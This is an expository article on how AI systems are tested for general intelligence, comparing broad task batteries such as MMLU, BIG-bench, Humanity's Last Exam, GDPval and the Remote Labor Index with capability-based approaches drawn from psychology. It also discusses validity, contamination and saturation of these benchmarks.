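# Testing AI for general intelligence: broad skill batteries and capability decomposition

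## What a test of general intelligence has to do, and the two ways of building one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists from 2001. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein et al., 2023) traces this history and compares nine definitions, many of which don't specify which tasks count or which people the machine has to match. Researchers can make such a definition precise by giving the system a set of tasks, scoring its results and comparing them with people's results.

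A claim of generality covers indefinitely many tasks, but any test contains a finite number. A chess rating supports a claim about chess because next year's games will be much like this year's, whereas "human ability across the board" includes tasks that nobody has written down yet. Morris and colleagues conclude that an AGI benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) would have to be a "living" one, to which testers keep adding. They also point out that a handful of tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not general, while no number of passes rules out a failure on some other task. They therefore suggest that testers keep looking for failures, and accept the system as general once those still undiscovered are probably too odd to matter. They don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and short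 of 100 percent, since no individual person performs consistently at everything either.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives a formula that makes the problem easier to see. Let *M* be the set of all the tasks that the claim covers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In simplified notation, the system's average performance *A* is then

$$A = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + p_3 r_3 + \dots$$

where each *p* is the weight of a task (the weights add up to 1) and each *r* is the system's expected result on it, since a system may do better on one attempt than on the next. A tester who draws tasks at random from *M*, with the weights as probabilities, gets an estimate of *A* whose error shrinks as the sample grows. For general intelligence nobody has *M*, and nobody agrees on the weights, so no test of it is a random sample in this sense. Random sampling is rare even for narrower abilities. Bean, Kearns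 and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1 percent drew any of their items at random. Another 12.3 percent used only datasets that happened to be at hand.

An average also hides failures on individual tasks. A system that does 95 tasks perfectly and scores zero on five has an average of 95 percent. Hernández-Orallo lists worst-case performance, the lowest result on any task in *M*, as another way to combine scores, and by that measure the same system gets zero. Which score is fairer depends on what the five tasks are.

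### Two routes

Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI system could run a small office by answering the mail, keeping the calendar, paying the invoices and calming down angry clients. One tester collects a hundred tasks from real offices and counts how many the system does well. This is a broad skill battery, a test made of many varied tasks that people can do. A second tester lists the abilities that office work draws on, say planning, memory, reading and social understanding, and tests each one separately. This tester then adds composite tasks, which require two or more of these abilities together, such as finding a meeting time for two colleagues who would rather avoid each other. This second method is capability decomposition. It depends on distinguishing a skill, which is being able to do a given kind of task (paying invoices), from a capability, which is an underlying ability that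 many tasks draw on (memory).

Hernández-Orallo calls the two approaches task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. He treats a task as a measuring instrument and an ability as a construct, which a researcher must first conceive of and then find exercises to represent. An ability may be necessary but not sufficient for a task, as spatial ability is for driving.

The main worry about the battery is that success on its tasks may be a poor predictor of success on tasks outside it. With decomposition, people mainly worry that the list of capabilities may be wrong or incomplete, and that a system that scores well on each capability may still be unable to do the work.

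The extreme case of the first worry is the well-known "big switch", a program that recognises which of the known tasks it is facing and runs a ready-made solution. It can score perfectly on the battery and still fail at tasks outside it. The case for measuring capabilities is largely that they help predict performance. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85 percent of all attempts is of little use without knowing the height of the bar, whereas knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is enough to predict failure at three.

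The study by Prunty and colleagues comes close to the office example. They drew up 18 capabilities, estimated them for six AI systems, and asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how much each capability mattered in their work. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. Researchers call this pattern a jagged profile. A cognitive profile lists a system's score on each capability, and a jagged one has very high scores alongside very low ones. The method's designers acknowledge that the employees rated how important each capability was, but not the minimum level the job requires, so a good match does not establish that the system can do the job. An organisation still has to test the system on some office tasks.

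Jagged profiles also make skill battery scores harder to interpret, because a system may compensate for a weak capability with a strong one. For example, a system with a poor memory might write everything down and reread its notes before each reply. Its answers would be right, and its score would not show the weakness. An employer may not mind, but the score gives much less assurance that the system will still do well when its notes run to ten thousand pages.

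Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that most tests measure the wrong quantity. Wang uses skill to mean *S*(*t*), a system's problem-solving score at time *t*, and intelligence to mean *S*′(*t*), the rate at which experience raises that score. The two go together in people because people start life with roughly similar abilities. Programs start with different abilities, so one with a high score today may be unable to learn. On this view, the tester should measure how much the office system improves between its first week and its tenth. A battery can account for learning by repeating its tasks after practice, and a decomposition can include learning among its capabilities. Wang also doubts that any single test could be conclusive, since every choice of problems brings its own bias.

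### What psychology supplies

Decomposition requires a list of parts, and psychologists have one for humans. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others. He explained this by a general factor, *g*, a term that now refers to the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different tests. Two people with the same overall score can still have quite different strengths.

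John Carroll later arranged the known abilities in a hierarchy of three levels. Psychologists combined his model with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge). The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory puts general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, which include fluid and crystallised intelligence, short-term memory, visual and auditory processing, reading and writing, and processing speed. At the base are narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) puts the number of narrow abilities at over 80. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). CHC theory has also become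 a template for testing machines, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) derives ten equally weighted components from it.

Applying the scheme to AI is difficult because psychologists derived it entirely from human data, and *g* describes how people differ from one another. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when researchers give them to AI, because they are designed to tell people apart or to judge a person's fitness for something. Such tests can leave out abilities that all adults share. Employers don't check whether an applicant for an office job can recognise a stapler or will still remember after lunch who the boss is, but these abilities do need to be checked in an AI system. Whether the scores of AI systems correlate as human scores do is a separate statistical question, and answering it requires data from many systems.

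### What a score depends on

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A standard cautionary example is a program of under 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo recounts that it averaged about 96 across twelve tests, close to the human average of 100, with scores from 59 to 112.5. The program identified the type of question and ran a routine written for that type, and its makers, who had seen the question types beforehand, said it was not intelligent. The tests may measure intelligence well in people, but the program's score was not evidence that it was intelligent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as though the result and the capability were the same thing, and Bean and colleagues found that only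 53.4 percent of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

A human baseline consists of the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The choice of group can decide whether an AI system counts as reaching human level. A system may do accounts better than a random sample of adults but worse than a group of bookkeepers. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they count only literate, fluent speakers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a sample of all ages and states of health includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier to reach. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in 32.4 percent of cases.

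Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. If the hundred office tasks and their solutions had been on the web for a year, a system might score well by recalling the solutions. Prunty and colleagues think psychologists' tests are especially exposed, because the tests are small and language models have probably been trained on them. The usual remedy is to keep test items secret. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends private test sets and an audit by an independent third party.

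A test is saturated when the leading systems all score so near the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. If they all complete 98 or 99 of the hundred office tasks, the remaining differences in score may be due to luck or badly written items, even if the systems differ a lot on harder work.

A test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and context during the test. A model that loses track of the week's appointments in a plain text window may handle them easily once it has a calendar program and a file for notes. Tools can also affect the human baseline, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in it may use them, including AI tools.

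### The roadmap of 2009

The choice between the two routes is older than today's language models. In October 2009, a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap for their field. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) presented the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They judged human general intelligence to be so heterogeneous that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of AGI was "practically impossible" to develop. They encouraged others to work on precise measures of particular capabilities and settled on a rough goal for general intelligence as a whole.

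The goal came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, who argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He derived the "employment test" from this definition, measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's post *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length, including his sample of jobs, which includes receptionist, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson asked colleagues who might call the test far too difficult what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

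This is the skill battery on the largest scale, and its advantage is that it needs no theory of the mind. But a fraction of jobs gives dishwashing and counselling equal weight, and judges have wide discretion over what counts as "acceptably". The fraction would also be the same whether the jobs were done by a thousand special-purpose programs or by the kind of system Nilsson wanted researchers to build, a single one that could learn any job. He was aware of this gap. In lecture slides from 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he listed activities that AI had mastered to some degree, such as game playing and speech recognition, and asked whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI. He then asked the same about processes such as reasoning, search and learning, but answered neither question.

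Adams and colleagues took the other half of their framework from *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010). A cognitive architecture is the part of an intelligent program that stays the same while its knowledge and tasks change. Laird and Wray described eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. For example, the environment is complex and changing, other agents affect the outcome, and the agent exists for a long time with limited computing power. They derived twelve requirements from these characteristics, including that the architecture must take on new tasks without reprogramming, hold beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, and learn continually as it works. They considered the requirements necessary but did not assume they were sufficient.

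They also named two challenges, both of which apply well beyond the architectures of 2010. The first is to find tasks and environments in which all the characteristics are present, so that a system has to meet every requirement at once. A hundred separate office tasks, each with a fresh start, don't do this, because none of them requires the system to remember on Friday what the client said on Monday. The second is that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the rest while still meeting the first ones. An office system might read and plan very well but be unable to learn from one week to the next, and a change that let it learn might make its planning worse.

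Adams and colleagues looked for tasks and left the problem of extension to individual research teams. They described six scenarios, each combining tasks with an environment. The article counts seven, perhaps because the preschool scenario has both robotic and virtual versions. In one scenario, the system learns a wide range of video games, including some unknown to its developers. In others, it takes part in a preschool, works through the grade-school reading curriculum, retells stories and scenes in another form, or joins a high school class through an avatar. The sixth scenario is the Wozniak test, named after a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot arrives at an unfamiliar house, explains itself at the door, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but gets no physical help.

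To turn scenarios into tests, the roadmap listed 14 areas of competency, including memory, attention, planning and social interaction, and matched tasks to them. In the preschool scenario, Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the coffee test, the robot has to cope with a pot that has lost its top. The roadmap therefore already combined the two routes, using a list of capabilities to keep the choice of tasks from being too narrow. It described the list as intuitive and said that the science of the day could not provide a complete one.

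The scenarios only partly meet the first challenge. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the reading curriculum is not a changing environment in any direct sense. In the high school scenario, hidden staff may see and hear for the system. The coffee test comes closest to using every ability at once, but it is a single chore that most ten-year-olds can manage.

They also recognized that any long list of tasks encourages developers to build a big switch, so they preferred a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks. The test could take place in any preschool, so developers could not know the setting in advance. Many of the competencies also involve learning, and a switch between programs that can each learn a great deal is already more than a trick.

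Despite their doubts about measurement, they offered a rough scale. A system that did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the competency areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. At 50 percent its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they could say that they were almost there. The scale treats the areas as interchangeable and assumes that a system can be extended to the ones it lacks. Laird and Wray's second challenge gives a reason to doubt that assumption. A system at 90 percent might be nearly finished, or its design might make the remaining areas impossible to add.

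## Large question suites: BIG-bench, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

The scenarios in the 2009 roadmap needed robots, kitchens and preschools, which makes such tests slow and expensive to run. Language models made broad testing much cheaper, because they can answer thousands of written questions in an afternoon and a program can mark the answers. MMLU and BIG-bench were the best-known batteries until they became too easy for leading models. Humanity's Last Exam followed in 2025, and the best models now answer more than half of it correctly.

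### MMLU and BIG-bench

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU test. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam.

Each MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The tester shows the model up to five solved examples from the subject, then the new question, and takes the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Only the letter is scored, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

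It is less clear how to average the subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses a version of MMLU with 13,232 questions across 56 subjects, with between 91 and 1,534 questions per subject. The largest subject accounts for 11.6 percent of the score if every question counts equally, but only 1.8 percent if every subject does. Counting every question equally makes the weights in Hernández-Orallo's formula depend on how many questions the students happened to find for each subject.

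Hendrycks and colleagues gave the test to crowd workers without special training, who scored 34.5 percent. They estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8 percent, using the 95th-percentile score on the original exam where it was available (about 87 percent in medicine) and educated guesses elsewhere. The expert figure therefore represents a group of specialists, each answering in their own field. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9 percent overall, ranging from 69 percent in US foreign policy to 26 percent in college chemistry. It could produce the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but still gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

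Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to remain a goal for models for a long time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models had passed 90 percent by January 2025, a little over four years after MMLU's release. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, has also become too easy for leading models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, now lists it under legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

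BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark of 2022, took its tasks from researchers rather than exam papers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* credits 450 authors at 132 institutions with its 204 tasks, which cover linguistics, chemistry, biology, social behaviour and other subjects. Human raters also did many of the tasks, and their average score served as the baseline. The best models soon beat that average on 65 percent of the tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023).

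Researchers then cut the collection down to 23 tasks that were still difficult, named BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules they used. They dropped any task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or a format other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. Only this last rule concerns what models can do, while the others favour tasks that are easy to run, grade and compare.

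By February 2025 models were scoring over 90 percent on BIG-Bench Hard as well, and developers had stopped reporting it. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) found that the scores partly overstated the models' abilities. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers. In a task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the text contained three line commands, so a model could get it right without working out the shape.

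Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one in the same area of reasoning, revising it until two Google reference models both scored below 70 percent. They also switched to combining the task scores with a harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down sharply. A model with 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a harmonic mean of 18 percent. The harmonic mean is a compromise between the ordinary average and the lowest score. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8 percent and the best reasoning model scored 44.8 percent.

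### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted Humanity's Last Exam to be the last academic test of its kind that models would need. Almost 1,000 experts in 50 countries wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes and the chance of co-authorship. The exam has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. One question is about the tendons that attach to a small bone in hummingbirds, and another is about the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. Coverage is uneven, with mathematics making up 41 percent of the questions, according to the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (전 (2026), in *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제*). SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026) reports that a single computer scientist contributed 73 questions, or about 3 percent of the exam.

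Questions were filtered in two stages. Contributors first tried each question on leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. All of the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, while one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it could have guessed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then improved these questions and chose among them in two rounds. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. Another language model, o3-mini, checks each answer against the reference and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

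Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, so some reference answers are wrong. After public corrections and two audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4 percent of the public questions. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect system would score about 85 percent. The real ceiling is probably higher, because reviewers sometimes dropped an objection after a colleague found a decades-old paper that settled the question.

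Humanity's Last Exam has no measured human baseline. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts experts at around 90 percent in their own fields but gives no source for the figure. Nobody could come close to that on the whole exam, so a model that scores 50 percent answers far more questions correctly than any one person could, though it may still do worse than a specialist in each subject.

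When Humanity's Last Exam was launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8.0 percent. The low scores were partly by design, since the developers had used these models to screen out easier questions. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, but the record in mid-February 2026 was 48.4 percent, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science.

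Later scores depend a good deal on whether the model had tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without them and 64.7 percent with web search and code execution, according to a web summary of its results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Artificial Analysis runs the exam without tools. In August 2026, its results page, *All evaluations*, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9 percent. In late October 2026, the best score with tools in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* was 70.0 percent, from Kimi K3.1 Pro by the Chinese company Moonshot. A score with tools partly measures how well a model searches, which matters for its usefulness but is different from what it knows.

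Phan and colleagues say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not on its own indicate AGI. They think it would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but the exam does not test open-ended research.

### What 300 passes can prove

A broad battery has one real statistical advantage. Suppose a tester draws *n* tasks at random from some domain and the system passes all of them. If its true failure rate in the domain is *f*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The limit is where

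$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *f*, that of 1 − *f* is about −*f*. With *n* = 300 the limit is 1 percent. A system that failed one task in a hundred would have only a 4.9 percent chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

The domain can be any size, even infinite, and the tester needs no theory of what intelligence consists of, but the tasks must be a random sample of the domain. The tasks in these suites were not sampled randomly. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources. BIG-Bench Hard kept tasks that were easy to grade. Humanity's Last Exam prohibited open-ended questions and accepted only questions that models of the time failed.

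To see how much this matters, suppose that the tester can only draw from a share *s* of the domain, say the tasks with short written answers. The 300 passes limit failures within that share, but the system might fail every task outside it. The most that the tester can say about the whole domain is then

$$f < s \cdot \frac{3}{n} + (1 - s)$$

If short written answers cover half of the domain, 300 passes support a failure rate below 50.5 percent across the whole domain. Raising the number to 30,000 lowers that limit only to 50.005 percent. More questions of the same kind would add almost no information, while a few from the other half would add a lot. Nobody knows what share *s* of "everything people can do" short written answers cover, but they certainly don't cover calming down an angry client.

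A model that can answer hard questions may still fail easy ones, so making a test harder than the domain it samples doesn't remove the need for a random sample. It is usually safe to infer that a person who can solve graduate problems in topology can also count the mugs in a photograph, but the same inference isn't safe for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when success had to be consistent across repeated attempts and variants. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception.

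Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure would surprise people. Their exam is therefore not a random sample of easy tasks either, and its failure rates don't carry over to everyday use. It still shows that passing hard questions does not guarantee passing easy ones.

### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues made the best-known case against general benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that a benchmark for "language understanding" also can't cover everything its name implies, and that adding more tasks would not fix this, because any dataset is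 finite, specific and tied to the context in which somebody made it.

As evidence, Raji and colleagues describe how developers chose benchmark tasks. They say the tasks in a benchmark of general ability should come from a systematic plan or a theory of that ability. For GLUE, a popular language benchmark, the developers instead asked colleagues informally for ideas, received about 30, and cut the list mainly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, took its categories from a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for another purpose, and 45 percent of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States. Raji and colleagues discuss only claims about a single ability such as vision or language, not AGI. If their argument holds for those claims, it applies even more strongly to a claim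 about all abilities at once.

The argument about finiteness seems weaker than the one about selection. As the 3/*n* rule shows, a finite sample can support a claim about an unlimited domain if someone defines the domain and samples from it fairly. Raji and colleagues are right that the makers of general benchmarks have done neither. These researchers would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors, auditing it for harm to particular groups, or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

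A review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues indicates that weaknesses in design and reporting are common. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on the final 445. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a contested definition. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching to score answers. Only 16.0 percent of the papers reported a statistical test or any estimate of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers often cannot tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

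Bean and colleagues also give an example of how a convenient source distorts a test. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, though an error of a few points would not change the overall findings.

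### Many imperfect tests together

People who use benchmarks can answer that they rarely need an absolute measure of general ability. They want to know which of two models is better, or whether this year's models are better than last year's. Many imperfect tests may be enough for that. If nine tests have independent errors of about the same size, the error of their average is a third as large. A model that leads on exams, programming and office work is probably the stronger one, even if each test is flawed.

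Artificial Analysis applies this principle in its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests range from 3,000 short factual questions to 91 office tasks in which the model has to produce files. The firm acknowledges that the index has limitations but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

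This is a reasonable way to rank models, and the critics' objections do little to weaken it. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. The index is mainly text-based and in English, so it wouldn't detect a weakness in handling video or Swahili, however many more English tests the firm added. A ranking also doesn't show how far any model is from human ability. The top model could be well below it, or above it in most respects. Factor studies examine how far scores on different suites rise and fall together.

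### Contamination and renewal

Contamination can distort even the ranking of models, because it affects some more than others, depending on their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure what a model had learned from the internet, which also contained the test questions, so contamination was a problem from the start.

This can happen without any cheating by developers. Bean and colleagues point out that when a benchmark is popular, researchers keep only the methods that raise scores on it, until the whole field has fitted its techniques to that one test. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems on which scores had risen steeply. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them.

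Phan and colleagues adopted the usual remedy of keeping a private set of questions alongside the public exam, and later assembled a second private set from late submissions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), testers use held-out questions to check periodically for overfitting. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably memorised some of them. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20 percent of their prompts, and five of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index are private. However, outsiders can't check private questions for wrong answers, and Phan and colleagues found many of their wrong answers through public scrutiny. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones.

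A model with web search can look up a public exam during the test. When testers ran Mythos Preview with tools, they blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. A second model then checked the transcripts for answers that had come from such sources, and the testers marked confirmed cases as wrong.

Rephrasing questions is an easier check. If a model answers a question correctly but fails when the names, numbers or wording change, it was relying on surface features of the text. Bean and colleagues recommend building such variations into benchmarks, since exams for people rarely repeat a question in different words and models are known to be sensitive to small changes. The four-prompt families in Humanity's First Exam are one example.

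The remaining defence is to keep replacing the questions. Phan and colleagues planned a version called HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new material. Artificial Analysis has already moved the original exam to its legacy list and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions. Replacing questions addresses both saturation and contamination, but it makes progress harder to track. The firm's page lists 14 retired evaluations, and a score on the current index can't be compared with one from an earlier version unless somebody runs the old models on the new tests. New questions also tend to be questions that current models get wrong. The rise from 8 to 55 percent on Humanity's Last Exam is progress on questions that the models of 2024 had failed, and models may have improved much less, or much more, on everything else.

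## Samples of paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most adults use their minds far more for work than for answering exam questions. Nilsson's employment test would have judged AI by the share of jobs it could do, which is very hard to measure. In autumn 2025, two groups each published a more manageable test, a battery of tasks taken from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval starts from national statistics and works down to individual tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, starts from projects that freelancers had already finished.

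### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product, including manufacturing, health care and real estate. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. They had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, using the task lists in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. The 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

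Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. The average task takes an expert seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the public tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

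The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three experts graded each attempt. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6 percent.

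The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so some of the wins probably reflect taste. Models lost most often because they had not followed all the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and a prompt that told it to check its layout, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 points.

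A score of 50 percent isn't quite parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good experts compete and a share *t* of their comparisons are ties, each of them wins or ties in

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

of the comparisons. The top score in February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, was 74 percent, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. At that rate of ties, parity would be 57 percent, so the experts already preferred the model's work to that of their fellow professionals more often than not.

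OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Without the absolute scores, that gain can't be compared with the 74 percent on the original test.

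### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that require physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that judges could not inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. They then advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43 categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, such as those that require talking to people, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

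Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently cut stone, with a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

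Human judges compare the AI system's work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so the judges now give an overall verdict with written reasons.

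According to Mazeika and colleagues, the judges agreed more than 94 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of the work at random would both reject nearly everything and so agree about 95 percent of the time.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best result was 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects, by the agent product Manus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8 percent, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2 percent. In July 2026 the rate rose sharply. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Early coverage, including Import AI (2026), gave 16.1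 percent for Fable 5. Even if the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be between roughly 12 and 21 percent.

Some of the rise is due to better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that in the first evaluations the agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the first round of these improvements gave it more time and software, so better models must account for a good part of the gain.

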